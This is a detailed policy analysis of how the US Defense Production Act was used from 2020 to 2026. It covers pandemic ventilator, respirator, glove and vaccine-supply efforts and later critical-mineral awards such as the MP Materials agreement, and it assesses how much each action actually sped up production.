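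The administration said GM was stalling over the investment. Trump (2020), in *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production Act*, called the talks productive but accused GM of "wasting time". Peter Navarro, the White House adviser who coordinated use of the Act, said GM had "dragged its heels for days". The two sides did disagree about money. The White House had reportedly planned to announce a deal earlier that week but delayed because of the projected $1 billion cost. Ventec also needed federal money to pay its suppliers, so a long negotiation could eventually have slowed the work.

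If the order sped up both the contract and production by a week, GM delivered roughly 1,500 more ventilators by a typical date that summer than it would have without the order. This estimate is generous, since GM did not wait for the contract before starting work. The federal purchase mattered much more, because GM was unlikely to build 30,000 ventilators without a buyer. But HHS could have bought them under an ordinary contract.

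The rating also gave GM and its suppliers a claim on scarce parts, which may have helped, although Ford's rated contract did not prevent its parts shortage. It also gave the stockpile priority in receiving the machines. Michigan Public (2020) quoted an official as saying that the contract let the government send them where they were needed most. Several governors had complained of bidding against one another, so central distribution could have been useful even if it added no ventilators.

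The case for the Act is even weaker for Philips. The company had been raising output since March and had permission to proceed before the president named it. The House staff report found no sign that officials used the Act to get a lower price or to speed up delivery of the cheaper ventilators already on order.

### Too late for the spring peak

The University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation projected that patients would need 32,000 ventilators at a peak in mid-April. GM had delivered about 10 by then. Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that the federal stockpile was down to 6,724 ventilators on 15 April and had sent 4,400 to New York. Hospitals had to get through the first wave with ventilators they owned or borrowed and those already in the stockpile. Richard Branson, a respiratory care specialist at the University of Cincinnati, thought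 that about 4,000 stockpiled ventilators had probably ended the shortage in New York and New Jersey.

Few ventilators were due under the contracts in time for that peak. The first two rows below come from the American Hospital Association's *HHS to increase Strategic National Stockpile's ventilator count*, and the later promises come from Philips's summary of HHS announcements.

| Date in 2020 | New ventilators promised by then | New ventilators received |
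|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 6,190 | – |
| 1 June | 35,700 | – |
| Mid-August | – | At least 94,352 |
| End of August | More than 156,000 | About 120,000 |
| End of December | More than 187,000 | Order cut to about 130,000 |

By the time manufacturers were producing ventilators in large numbers, doctors had changed how they treated COVID-19. They more often gave patients oxygen through the nose, fitted them with breathing masks or laid them on their stomachs. In the spring, forecasters had assumed that a third of hospitalized patients would need a ventilator, but by August they assumed less than a quarter. States had also asked for far more ventilators than they turned out to need.

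Nearly all the new ventilators therefore went into storage. By early September the stockpile had sent out about 13,000 ventilators since the pandemic began, but only about 2,300 of those were newly bought. About 118,000 new machines, or 98 percent of those received, were still in the stockpile. About 50,000 of these were Ford's transport devices, and HHS had not decided what kind of medical facility should get them.

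Navarro argued that ordering too many ventilators was safer than ordering too few. When officials placed the orders, forecasts from Columbia and Johns Hopkins universities suggested that the country might need 200,000 to 300,000 ventilators, so an order for about 200,000 was reasonable. It was harder to justify by May, when experts expected the country to need about half that number, yet HHS did not cancel the large contracts until the end of August. Some of the stored ventilators proved useful later. The federal government sent Florida 200 from the stockpile during a later wave, when the state had far more COVID-19 patients in hospitals than at the July 2020 peak, according to The Week's *As COVID-19 hospitalizations rise, federal government sends hundreds of ventilators to Florida*.

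## Respirators, gloves and vaccine inputs, 2020 to 2021

Nurses treating COVID-19 patients could need several new N95 respirators in one shift. An N95 is a tight-fitting mask that filters out at least 95 percent of very small airborne particles. American factories made about 46 million in March 2020. By May 2021 they were making 281 million a month, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), a summary of how agencies used the Act in the pandemic. Much of the supply in the first months came from factories abroad, so redirected respirators need to be distinguished from those made on new American machines.

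### The 3M order

HHS placed its first big respirator orders in the last week of March 2020. Russell dates a rated contract with 3M, worth $172.9 million, to 26 March. On 2 April President Trump invoked the Act to make 3M prioritize respirator orders from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The HHS contract seems to have come before the invocation, but its rating may have been added later, since officials can add a rating to an existing order, as HHS did with at least one order for masks.

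3M (2020) welcomed the order but objected to a separate request that it stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. It warned that health workers there depended on its supplies and that other countries would probably retaliate, leaving the United States with fewer respirators overall. 3M and the government settled within days. On 6 April, 3M (2020) announced a plan to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its plant in China, and to keep supplying its customers in Canada and Latin America.

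FEMA placed its first rated order with 3M on 15 April, 13 days after the invocation. A FEMA official told GAO that 166.5 million of the respirators FEMA had ordered had arrived by 10 September, 161 days after the invocation. These were almost certainly the imported respirators, because the import plan was for exactly that number. The plan ran only to early July, so the last of them may have arrived well before September.

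The imports helped American hospitals, but the order did not create the capacity to make them. 3M had begun raising production in January and had already doubled its worldwide output. Without the deal, other buyers would presumably have bought most of these respirators. It is also unclear how much the Act helped bring them to the United States, because a rating could bind 3M but not override Chinese export controls. 3M had needed China's approval to ship 10 million respirators earlier that week.

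Later reports often cite a much larger figure. GAO counted 12 rated contracts and orders, with five companies, for about 889 million respirators. In its 2021 summary, GAO wrote that ratings "prioritized delivery" of over 800 million. Both figures count respirators ordered. By November 2020, HHS had not given GAO any delivery figures for its share of the orders.

### Keeping equipment in the country

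On 3 April, the day after the 3M order, the president directed FEMA to allocate scarce protective equipment to domestic use. FEMA issued its allocation order on 10 April (Federal Register, 2021). It covered N95 and other filtering respirators, air-purifying respirators, surgical masks and surgical gloves. FEMA worked with customs officers to check the shipment data that exporters already had to file electronically, and could then hold a shipment for American buyers (FEMA, 2020). It published ten exemptions to the order on 21 April.

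FEMA extended the order twice. The last version covered fewer kinds of surgical mask but added certain syringes and hypodermic needles (FEMA, 2021). The order expired on 30 June 2021, and FEMA's *Information Update about the Export Allocation Rule on Medical Supplies and Equipment* (2021) confirmed that no restrictions remained.

FEMA officials told Russell that this was the first time the United States had allocated finished products. Earlier allocation orders had controlled raw materials. Giving a tank maker enough copper during the Korean War could keep its factory running, whereas holding finished masks at a port only changes who receives them.

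In April 2020, HHS also used the allocation power to make two American companies sell it a shipment of imported face masks. The Justice Department prosecuted people for hoarding, and in one case seized more than 500,000 pairs of disposable gloves, along with masks and gowns. In September 2020, FEMA had open requests from states and other authorities for 149.3 million nitrile gloves, the synthetic-rubber kind that hospitals prefer, so a seizure of that size could meet only about 1 percent of the requests.

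### New respirator lines

The Department of Defense made three Title III awards to respirator makers in mid-April. An Air Force office finalized the contracts within five days of White House approval, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force expedites N95 mask production contract awards*. Pentagon officials told GAO that the presidential determination normally required before such an award takes six to 12 months. A pandemic waiver removed that step and probably saved more time than anything the contracting officers did.

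The government funded five respirator projects that spring. The dates and amounts below come from GAO's November 2020 list, with annual capacity converted to a monthly rate.

| Company | Award date in 2020 | Federal money | Planned monthly increase | Under Title III? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | 15 April | $27.3 million | 12 million | Yes |
| O&M Halyard | 15 April | $29.3 million | 12.5 million | Yes |
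| 3M | 17 April | $76.0 million | 13 million | Yes |
| 3M | 1 May | $126.0 million | 26 million | Almost certainly not |
| Moldex-Metric | 8 May | $20.1 million | 5 million | Unclear |

The second 3M award, for $126 million, appears not to have been a Title III project, although 3M (2020) described both of its contracts as made under the authority of the DPA. GAO found only six Title III projects for medical supplies, worth about $200 million together. The first three awards in the table account for $133 million of that, leaving only about $67 million for the other projects.

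3M avoided waiting for the expansion of its South Dakota plant by having a company that built its production equipment make respirators too. The new machines were to start work in Wisconsin in June, about two months after the first award, and move later to the expanded plant.

The Department of Defense's *DOD Details $133 Million Defense Production Act Title 3 COVID-19 Project* gives an unusually specific estimate of the time the awards would save. It forecast that O&M Halyard would finish its HHS order in 12 months instead of 18, and Honeywell in 10 months instead of 13. The Pentagon published these forecasts to explain its own spending, but their baseline at least assumes that the companies already had federal orders.

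The case for 3M's first award is less clear. The Pentagon promised that the award would add 13 million respirators a month by June. Eleven days before the award, 3M had forecast that its output would rise by 15 million a month by the same date, from 35 million to 50 million. Some of the output credited to the award may therefore have already been planned. 3M also paid for another 22 million a month itself.

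By May 2021, about a year after the awards, four federally funded projects had added more than 50 million respirators a month. National output had risen by 235 million a month, so these projects account for a little over a fifth of the increase. Manufacturers' own investments must explain much of the rest, though large federal orders probably made them more willing to invest. GAO interviewed six companies that had received federal expansion funding. Five said it let them grow faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it, though as recipients they had some reason to praise it.

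Domestic respirator capacity exceeded estimated American demand by May 2021, 13 months after the 3M order. Hospitals had needed the respirators much earlier. In September 2020, FEMA did not expect the supply of medical N95s to catch up with demand until January 2021.

Ratings could do little about one cause of the shortage, a lack of meltblown fabric. Respirators and ventilators both use this mat of very fine plastic fibers to trap particles. One manufacturer told GAO that a rated order had helped it get the fabric in time. But at one point more than ten companies with priority ratings were trying to buy it, and a rating gave none of them an advantage over the others. HHS had to help them find other suppliers and other ways to make the fabric. Between May and July 2020 the government also spent $18.2 million on three projects to make more filter material.

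### Vaccine inputs and the buyers who had to wait

Agencies placed 73 priority ratings on medical contracts and orders between March 2020 and September 2021. GAO's figures show that the emphasis moved quickly from protective equipment to vaccines and tests.

| Type of supply | March–June 2020 | July–December 2020 | January–September 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators, ventilators and other medical supplies | 22 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
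| Vaccine supplies, such as syringes, vials and equipment | 3 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Vaccines and treatments | 0 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Diagnostic tests | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 33 | 15 | 73 |

Six of the ratings were on contracts to manufacture vaccines, and these ratings also applied to orders far down the supply chain. Many vaccine makers grow cells in a bioreactor, a tank often lined with a sterile, single-use plastic bag, then purify the product with filters and put it into vials. A company with a rated vaccine contract had to pass the rating on when it ordered bags, filters and vials.

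Suppose a supplier makes 1,000 bioreactor bags a month and its regular customers use 900. If vaccine makers place rated orders for 700, only 300 remain for the regular customers, who lose two-thirds of their usual supply even though the factory is working at full capacity. Those customers may be making cancer drugs, flu vaccine or a COVID-19 vaccine for another country.

Vaccine makers told GAO that the ratings helped them keep a steady flow of supplies, but one warned that ratings could limit the supply of other lifesaving medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because Catalent, the contractor that filled the vials, had to give its production slots to rated vaccine orders. Horizon resumed supply the following spring.

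Officials tried to anticipate such conflicts. HHS wrote a template for assessing how a proposed rating would affect other contracts. Agencies also discussed whether rating liquid oxygen for hospitals would leave too little for water treatment plants and space launches. They met several times about plastic resin, which is used to make both syringes and firehoses and was scarce after storms in Texas and Louisiana.

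The best-known complaint came from Adar Poonawalla, the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume. In April 2021 he publicly asked President Biden to lift an "embargo" on raw materials. His company was short of American bags and filters, mainly for its version of the Novavax vaccine. American officials replied that they had not banned exports. This was true, but a rating can look much like a ban to a foreign buyer, whose unrated order has to wait if rated American orders fill a supplier's schedule for months.

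The White House promised on 25 April to find materials for the Serum Institute's AstraZeneca vaccine. In early June it removed the priority ratings for the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, none of which American regulators had authorized. Suppliers could then decide which of these makers' orders to fill first. The change allowed other orders to be filled sooner but did not increase the supply of bags or filters.

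### Warp Speed and the Merck plants

The ratings were only part of the reason the vaccine program moved quickly. Operation Warp Speed, the federal program to develop and make COVID-19 vaccines, also agreed to buy hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. In July 2020, it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. It paid other companies to manufacture "at risk", which meant making doses before trials had finished and throwing them out if the vaccine failed.

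This overlap is the main reason that people could get vaccinated within days of the first authorization, in December 2020. If companies had waited for trial results before equipping their plants, the first large deliveries would probably have come months later. A rating could not have made up that time, because the companies would have had few supply orders to apply it to. Ratings mattered more when all the companies were producing at the same time, because bags, filters and pumps were then among the things limiting output. In February 2021 the government widened Pfizer's priority to cover filling pumps and filtration equipment. Pfizer had already been delivering doses for almost two months, so this rating could only have affected later volume.

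HHS also placed priority ratings on syringe contracts early, signing three in May 2020, seven months before a COVID-19 vaccine was available. The syringes were meant to be ready before the vaccine, so the time between the contracts and the first use of the syringes for COVID-19 vaccination does not measure how quickly they were produced.

The plan to convert two Merck plants came much later. On 2 March 2021, three days after regulators authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, President Biden announced that Merck would help its competitor make it. One plant would produce the vaccine and the other would fill vials. The government offered about $105 million for the work and promised to use the Act to get equipment. Officials warned that the conversion would take months. Biden also said that day that the country would have enough vaccine for every adult by the end of May, so the Merck plants were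 mainly a backup in case of problems elsewhere and a source of later doses. The delivery time can be measured from the announcement, but only with a confirmed date for the first usable dose from either plant.

### Sixty projects, mostly outside Title III

By September 2021, agencies had also funded 60 projects to expand medical production, for about $3.1 billion. Only six, worth about $200 million, used Title III. HHS paid for the other 54, worth about $2.9 billion, with pandemic relief funds, and the Pentagon handled the contracts.

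| Product | Projects | Federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and testing materials | 30 | $1,773 million |
| Protective equipment | 18 | $958 million |
| Vaccine supplies | 3 | $230 million |
| Pharmaceuticals and other | 4 | $90 million |
| Materials for protective equipment and ventilators | 5 | $26 million |

Some of the projects funded outside Title III look like classic uses of the Act, such as building a domestic industry to replace imports. Projects outside Title III still help in estimating how quickly the government can create capacity, because the engineering and the market were the same whichever law supplied the money. If $2.9 billion of this work could go ahead under ordinary spending laws, it did not need Title III.

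GAO counted a project as complete when the company began producing at the agreed higher rate. Nineteen projects had reached that point by September 2021. Officials expected 29 more to finish within a year and the last 12 by September 2024.

HHS and FEMA had little practice with the Act when the pandemic began. Three of 20 HHS contracting officers had used Title I before. FEMA's office for the Act had four full-time employees, who had to train many of the 26 people sent to help them. A 2019 exercise had shown that officials were unsure how the Act applied to medical shortages, but HHS had not acted on the resulting recommendations before the pandemic. *COVID-19 and Domestic PPE Production*, a congressional research report, found that agencies appeared to apply the Act's tools selectively and unevenly.

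### Why the glove plants stalled

Americans use more than 100 billion exam gloves a year, nearly all of them from Asia. Respirator makers could expand existing American factories, but the glove program had to build most of an industry. Between May and September 2021, the government began ten projects to make nitrile gloves and their raw materials. GAO reported that these should add about 1.5 billion gloves a month by September 2024. HHS funded the awards below from relief laws, so none is a Title III case.

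| Company | Federal award | Promised output | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renco | $35 million added in May 2021 | 166.7 million gloves a month by November 2022 | Four new lines still not fully assembled in November 2023 |
| US Medical Glove | $63.6 million in May 2021 | 2.31 billion gloves a year by May 2023 | Promoting American-made gloves in 2026, scale uncertain |
| Blue Star NBR | $123.1 million in May 2021 | 90,000 metric tons of rubber a year by August 2022 | Not open by about spring 2024 |
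| United Safety Technology | $96.1 million | Production within about a year of March 2022 | No gloves after two years; contract terminated |

*DOD Announces $226.3 Million in Industrial Base Expansion Actions* (2021) gives the terms of the first three awards. Blue Star is the clearest example of how a project can meet its contract and still produce nothing. The company was to build a plant in Wythe County, Virginia, to make nitrile butadiene rubber, the raw material for the gloves. It finished the federally funded phase in May 2023, nine months late, according to Cardinal News (2023). When a reporter visited that autumn for WAER's *More medical gloves are coming from China* (2023), the reactors and mixing tanks were empty. The chief executive, Scott Maier, said he needed another $60 million to $70 million to finish the plant and connect it to utilities. He said officials had told him that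 the contract required him to create the capacity to make rubber but did not require him to make any.

Maier had planned to build a glove factory next door and share some of the costs. He wanted to pay for it with a federal loan from a program set up under the Act. He told WSLS (2023) that the lending agency wrote in December 2021 to say it could not complete the loan before the program expired in March 2022. The agency disputes this and says Blue Star withdrew its application. Either way, the program was slow. GAO found that the government made only one Title III loan between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. It made that loan in 2023, after the two-year program had ended.

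Blue Star also had too few possible customers, so more money would not have solved the whole problem. Maier said the plant needed to sell 40,000 to 45,000 tons of rubber a year to break even. Its full output of 90,000 tons would make 12 billion ordinary gloves or 6 billion thick ones. In late 2023 HHS expected its investments to provide capacity for only about 2.4 billion gloves a year by September 2024, which would need roughly 18,000 tons of rubber, or 36,000 if all were thick. The plant would have lost money even if all the funded glove makers had run at full capacity and bought only from Blue Star.

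Glove makers had the same problem. Chinese gloves sold for about two cents each, and hospitals had little reason to pay more. Renco received its first award, for $22.4 million, in July 2020, and its New Hampshire subsidiary planned to double its plant and workforce, according to Senator Shaheen's office. By November 2023 it had laid off more than 100 workers. Its chief executive said equipment costs had soared and that he had neither the money nor the orders to make exam gloves. He offered to start making them if the government or another customer signed a long-term contract.

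United Safety Technology, a new company whose founder came from Wall Street, planned to make gloves in a former steelworks near Baltimore. The Baltimore Banner reported that HHS had terminated the company's contract for cause and that private investors had withdrawn after seeing the prices of Chinese gloves. Two of the six companies that had shared $574 million for glove production were making gloves, including Showa, the only established glove manufacturer in the group.

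US Medical Glove has lasted longer. In June 2026 it was promoting gloves approved for airport security officers (U.S. Medical Glove Company, *U.S.-Made Gloves Receiving Widespread Acclaim*, 2026). Federal approval could provide some steady demand, but it does not show that the company ever reached 2.31 billion gloves a year.

The awards paid for machines and buildings and left the companies to find buyers. Under the 1953 nickel contract, the government had advanced the cost of the smelter and also agreed to buy the metal. A similar promise to buy gloves would have been expensive in normal years, when imports are cheap, and Eric Toner of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought it would be hard to win political support for one. Without such a promise, a plant built for emergencies has to survive on everyday sales. Some successful projects also had trouble finding buyers after the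 pandemic. A company that used Title III money to make more testing swabs closed one of its factories in late 2023 because demand had fallen.

### FEMA's voluntary agreement

FEMA also tried to coordinate the supply of medical goods through a voluntary agreement under Title VII. FEMA began work on the agreement in April 2020, when shortages were severe. The agreement took effect on 17 August, after the Attorney General approved it, and FEMA held the first meeting to carry it out in October. Its plan for protective equipment followed on 8 December, about eight months after work began.

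By then, agencies and companies had found other ways to coordinate. A federal supply chain task force had been working with distributors since the spring, and from 29 March it had been flying in equipment from overseas to cut shipping times from weeks to days. FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the agreement came too late to have a meaningful effect and duplicated other work.

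Russell told Congress that FEMA blamed the delay partly on the Act's compulsory waiting periods, including one for the Attorney General's approval. The waits exist because the agreement protects rivals who discuss supplies and customers in ways that would otherwise risk prosecution. But the law made no exception for an emergency in which hospitals were running out of masks. In November 2024 FEMA asked Congress for more flexibility.

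The waiting periods before approval explain only part of the delay, because at least six more weeks passed between the agreement taking effect and the first meeting. FEMA had also never set up an agreement like this for medical supplies. Officials said in 2021 that they had learned the procedure and could do it faster next time, and that they had a list of industry contacts to use until 2025. By June 2025 the agreement was no longer active.

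## Critical minerals since 2022

The new glove plants struggled mainly because they could not match Chinese prices. Mineral projects have the same problem, and most also need years of drilling, permits and construction before they can sell anything. Since 2022, two presidents have used Title III to speed up these projects. The clearest gain in output by late 2026 was at a rare earth site in California, where the mine was already running.

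### The battery minerals determination of 2022

On 31 March 2022 President Biden found under section 303 that mining and processing materials for large batteries was essential to the national defense. The *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2022) names lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and manganese as examples of these materials.

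The determination told the Pentagon to support three kinds of work:

- feasibility studies for "mature" mining and processing projects;
- recovery of by-products at existing mines, waste sites and factories;
- modernization to improve productivity, safety and environmental performance.

A feasibility study is the detailed engineering and cost estimate that lenders want before they finance a mine. The other two kinds of work mostly apply to sites that already operate. A final phrase allowed any other activity under the same part of section 303, so the Pentagon could also help a new mine, but the emphasis was on preparation and improvement. The press article *Biden's Defense Production Act order promises money to miners* (Holzman, 2022) described a bolder use of the money, to help jump-start new mines or expand existing ones.

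The determination gave the Pentagon no new power over permits. Its fourth section states that mines and plants must still comply with all federal and state permitting, environmental and safety laws. The determination also gave miners no priority for equipment, because it did not invoke Title I. *2022 Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Large-Capacity Batteries* (Peters, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adds that loans would have needed separate funding from Congress, and subsidy payments on minerals would have needed further findings by the president.

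In the same document, Biden made the findings that section 303 requires and waived both the requirement to make them and the $50 million limit. The Pentagon took more than 14 months to sign its first large awards for battery minerals. It reached agreements with the cobalt company Jervois in June 2023, Graphite One in July, and the lithium producer Albemarle and the nickel explorer Talon in September. By comparison, GM had a ventilator contract 12 days after the president's order. Waiting for money probably caused part of the delay in the mineral awards. Congress provided $600 million for DPA activities in a Ukraine spending law in May 2022 and another $500 million in the Inflation Reduction Act that August, though neither sum was only for minerals.

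### Executive Order 14241 and what followed

President Trump's order of 20 March 2025, *Immediate Measures To Increase American Mineral Production* (Federal Register, 2025), went much further. It covered every mineral on the government's critical list, along with uranium, copper, potash, gold and anything else that the head of a White House energy council chose to add. It applied to processing and refining as well as mining, and to products such as magnets and battery parts.

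The order made three changes to how officials could use Title III. It waived the findings and the $50 million limit for minerals, relying on the national energy emergency Trump had declared in January. It delegated the section 303 power to the Secretary of Defense, who could then choose projects without a new presidential determination for each mineral. And it gave the power to make purchases, loans and loan guarantees to the head of the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that mainly invests in poorer countries.

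Giving the DFC this role was unlikely to save much time at first. The agency had run the pandemic loan program, which made only one loan. DFC officials blamed the slow pace partly on receiving more applications than they had expected and on complicated dealings with other agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration's Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production* (2025).

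Unlike the 2022 determination, the order also addressed permits. It gave agencies ten days to list every mineral project awaiting their approval and another ten to identify those they could approve immediately. These deadlines helped projects whose paperwork was nearly complete but could do little for a company that was still drilling. Environmental laws continued to apply because the order required agencies to act only within their existing authority.

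The administration has since used other powers. An August 2026 order on battery scrap and tungsten waste used allocation to keep material in the country. Smith (2026), in *Trump administration to back US minerals projects with $500 million in grants*, reports that the Department of Energy was preparing $500 million in grants for seven mineral and battery companies that same month, but does not describe them as DPA awards. Much of the money for new capacity may therefore come from outside the Act, as with medical supplies in the pandemic.

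Title III could still become a much larger source. The Pentagon has requested $6.4 billion of DPA money for strategic and critical materials in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. H.R. 7688, the bill to renew the Act, would also create a Critical Minerals Resilience Initiative to make grants, purchases and purchase commitments.

### What seven awards have delivered

The awards below went to projects at very different stages. The four from June 2023 onward are for minerals named in the 2022 determination. The rare earth awards of 2020 and 2021 followed findings that President Trump signed in July 2019.

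| Company and mineral | Award date | Federal money | Purpose | Planned production | Position | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, light rare earths, California | November 2020 | $9.6 million | Refinery | 2022 | Producing since 2023 | Material |
| Lynas, rare earths, Texas | February 2021 | $30.4 million | Refinery | By mid-2026 | Construction in doubt in August 2025 | Neither |
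| Perpetua, antimony and gold, Idaho | December 2022 | $24.8 million, later about $59 million | Studies for permits and engineering | About 2028 | Construction began in October 2025 | Study |
| Jervois, cobalt, Idaho | June 2023 | $15 million | Drilling and studies | None set | Mine idle from 2023; bankruptcy in 2025 | Study work |
| Graphite One, graphite, Alaska | July 2023 | $37.5 million | Feasibility study | About 2030 | Study finished in spring 2025 | Study |
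| Talon, nickel, Minnesota and Michigan | September 2023 | $20.6 million | Exploration | None set | No mine at its Minnesota deposit in 2025 | Drilling data |
| Albemarle, lithium, North Carolina | September 2023 | $90 million | Mining equipment | 2025 to 2030 | Still seeking permits in 2025 | Neither |

Only the MP Materials award has clearly led to material for sale. The government paid Graphite One and Perpetua for studies and received them, so the lack of graphite or antimony for sale does not make those awards failures. Any new supply from the two projects would come several years after the awards.

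Albemarle's award was the largest in the table and paid for trucks and other equipment to reopen an old mine at Kings Mountain. The Pentagon announced a five-year range for the start of production. The wide range reflects the uncertainty, but it means the project can hardly be judged late before 2030.

The Australian company Lynas mines rare earths at home and refines them in Malaysia. In 2023 the Pentagon raised its planned contribution to the company's Texas refinery to about $258 million, but in 2025 Lynas said it might not build the plant. By then it had begun separating heavy rare earths in Malaysia, so the delay in Texas had less to do with the chemistry than with the site, its costs and the terms on which the Pentagon would buy the output.

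### MP Materials before the 2025 deal

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium, go into the strongest permanent magnets, which car makers use in electric motors and weapons makers use in guided missiles. The industry sells the pair together as NdPr. Small amounts of two scarcer "heavy" rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, help these magnets keep their strength when hot.

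MP Materials owns the mine at Mountain Pass, California. Lazenby (2026), in *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*, calls the company America's only rare earth miner. The previous owner went bankrupt in 2015, and MP restarted the mine in 2018, before any of the awards described here. For several years, the company mainly mined and concentrated ore and sold the concentrate to China for separation.

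The DPA award of November 2020, made 16 months after the findings of July 2019, helped pay for equipment to separate light rare earths at Mountain Pass. The plant began producing separated NdPr in the second half of 2023, about four years after the findings and almost three after the award. Russell counts an expansion of light rare earth separation at an unnamed American company, almost certainly the Mountain Pass project, among the completed Title III investments. The federal share of $9.6 million was small compared with what MP spent on the plant.

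In February 2022 MP received another $35 million to separate heavy rare earths. That money came from the Pentagon's Industrial Base Analysis and Sustainment program, which is not part of the DPA. Accounts of the company's federal support often group the two awards.

The figures below come from company announcements and trade press reports, including Argus Media's *MP ups NdPr oxide and REO output in 3Q*. Totals marked "about" are based on the company's published growth rates. The last column shows the amount of rare earth oxide in the mine's concentrate.

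| Quarter | NdPr oxide produced (metric tons) | Rare earth oxide in concentrate (metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 272 | 9,084 |
| July–September 2024 | 478 | 13,742 |
| January–March 2025 | about 563 | about 12,200 |
| April–June 2025 | about 596 | – |
| July–September 2025 | 721 | 13,254 |
| January–March 2026 | 917 | 12,983 |
| July–September 2026 | 1,018 | – |

MP Materials' Mountain Pass mine in California produced slightly less in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but the company's output of neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) rose by half. The increase came from refining concentrate in California that MP had previously shipped abroad. A company that first had to open a mine could not have added this supply in the same time.

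Even so, the refinery was not yet running at its design rate of about 500 tons a month. *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that it ran above 450 tons a month for parts of the third quarter of 2026. The volume lag was therefore at least 70 months from the November 2020 award, or more than seven years from the 2019 findings.

### The July 2025 agreement

On 9 July 2025, 111 days after Executive Order 14241, MP signed agreements with the Pentagon that made the government a shareholder, a lender, a customer and a guarantor of the company's prices.

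| Part of the deal | Main terms | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | $400 million of preferred stock, plus rights to buy more | Probably DPA Title III |
| Price floor | $110 a kilogram for NdPr over ten years | Probably DPA Title III |
| Magnet purchases | All output of a new plant for ten years, with some sales to private customers | Probably DPA Title III |
| Loan | $150 million for heavy rare earth separation | Office of Strategic Capital, outside the DPA |

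The price floor and the promise to buy magnets resemble the purchase commitments that Title III has supported since the 1950s. The legal basis for the share purchase is easier to dispute, because Section 303 lists purchases, commitments and help in developing capacity, and a company's stock is not an industrial material. If, on signing the deal, the government had converted its preferred shares and used its rights to buy more, it would have owned roughly 15 percent of MP, the level at which H.R. 7688 would bar such purchases. MP Materials' *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter lists challenges to the agreements and problems with their funding as risks.

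Some effects of the deal came quickly. MP stopped selling to Chinese customers, which widened its loss for the third quarter of 2025, according to Reuters' *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). Like a priority rating, this changed who received the material but did not increase the supply. The price floor took effect on 1 October 2025, 84 days after the signing (MP Materials, 2025).

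The price floor works like the one in the Cold War mining example. MP sold NdPr for an average of $47 a kilogram in the third quarter of 2024. At that price, a floor of $110 would cost $63 a kilogram, or about $63 million on quarterly sales of 1,000 tons. At the price of about $100 that the company expected in late 2026, the floor would cost about $10 a kilogram, or $10 million on the same sales. That is close to the $8 a kilogram that MP's finance chief forecast.

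The payments have fallen as the market has recovered. MP recorded $42.3 million of income from the price floor in the first quarter of 2026, or about $42 for each kilogram of NdPr sold, according to MP Materials (2026). MP Materials' *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter shows $17.6 million. MP still made a net loss in both quarters, but it reported an adjusted profit in the third quarter, helped by higher NdPr sales and a one-time sale of stockpiled material.

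The deal has had less visible effect on how much NdPr the company makes. Third-quarter output grew by 243 tons (51 percent) from 2024 to 2025, nearly all of it before the deal could have changed production, and by 297 tons (41 percent) from 2025 to 2026. Output seems to have continued a rise that began before the deal. The price floor might matter much more in a slump, when MP would otherwise have reason to cut output or resume sales to China.

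Magnets take longer. MP had begun work on its first magnet plant, in Fort Worth, Texas, years before the July 2025 agreement, with General Motors as the main customer. It started making magnets there in December 2025. By November 2026 it had completed customer qualification and was planning its first saleable shipments to GM before the end of the year. It expected volumes to stay modest until the second half of 2027, when it also expected to be supplying Apple. Because the plant was already under way before the agreement, its timeline doesn't show how fast the agreement can create capacity.

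The agreement's success depends mainly on a second, much larger magnet plant that MP calls 10X. The company expects to begin commissioning it in late 2028, more than three years after the signing. As of November 2026, 16 months after the signing, 10X had delivered no magnets, and none were due for another two years.

### Where the years go

A new mine has to pass through a series of stages, and money can shorten some of them much more than others.

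A company first drills many holes to learn how much ore there is, how rich it is and how its quality varies. It then tests samples to find out whether it can extract the metal at a reasonable cost. Talon's award paid for this work. More money buys more drill rigs, but short drilling seasons and slow laboratory tests still limit the pace, and the drilling may show that the deposit isn't worth mining.

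Graphite One said that federal money helped it finish its feasibility study more than a year ahead of schedule. Even if that is right, the mine may not open a year earlier. If the company can seek permits while it works on the study, and the permits take longer than the study would have taken, finishing the study early saves no time. If the permit application depends on the finished study, finishing a year early would save the full year.

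Perpetua's project shows how long permits can take. The company submitted its mining plan to the Forest Service in 2016 and received a final decision in January 2025. The first Pentagon award came more than six years into that review. It paid for environmental and engineering work that the company needed to finish, which may have prevented further delay. The site is also polluted with waste from earlier mining, so some of the review dealt with problems that a faster process would still have had to address.

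Once a company has its permits, it has to raise money for construction. Chinese competition matters most at this stage, because lenders look at the price the mine can expect over 10 or 20 years. Jervois suspended construction at its Idaho cobalt mine in 2023 because cobalt prices had fallen, although it had already spent heavily on the site. The Pentagon then paid for drilling and studies there, which could increase the estimated size of the deposit but not the price of cobalt.

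A mine with a processing plant usually takes two or three years to build. The Mountain Pass refinery and the Fort Worth magnet plant both took less time than a new site would have, because MP already had ore, water, power and workers at Mountain Pass and a committed customer for the Fort Worth plant.

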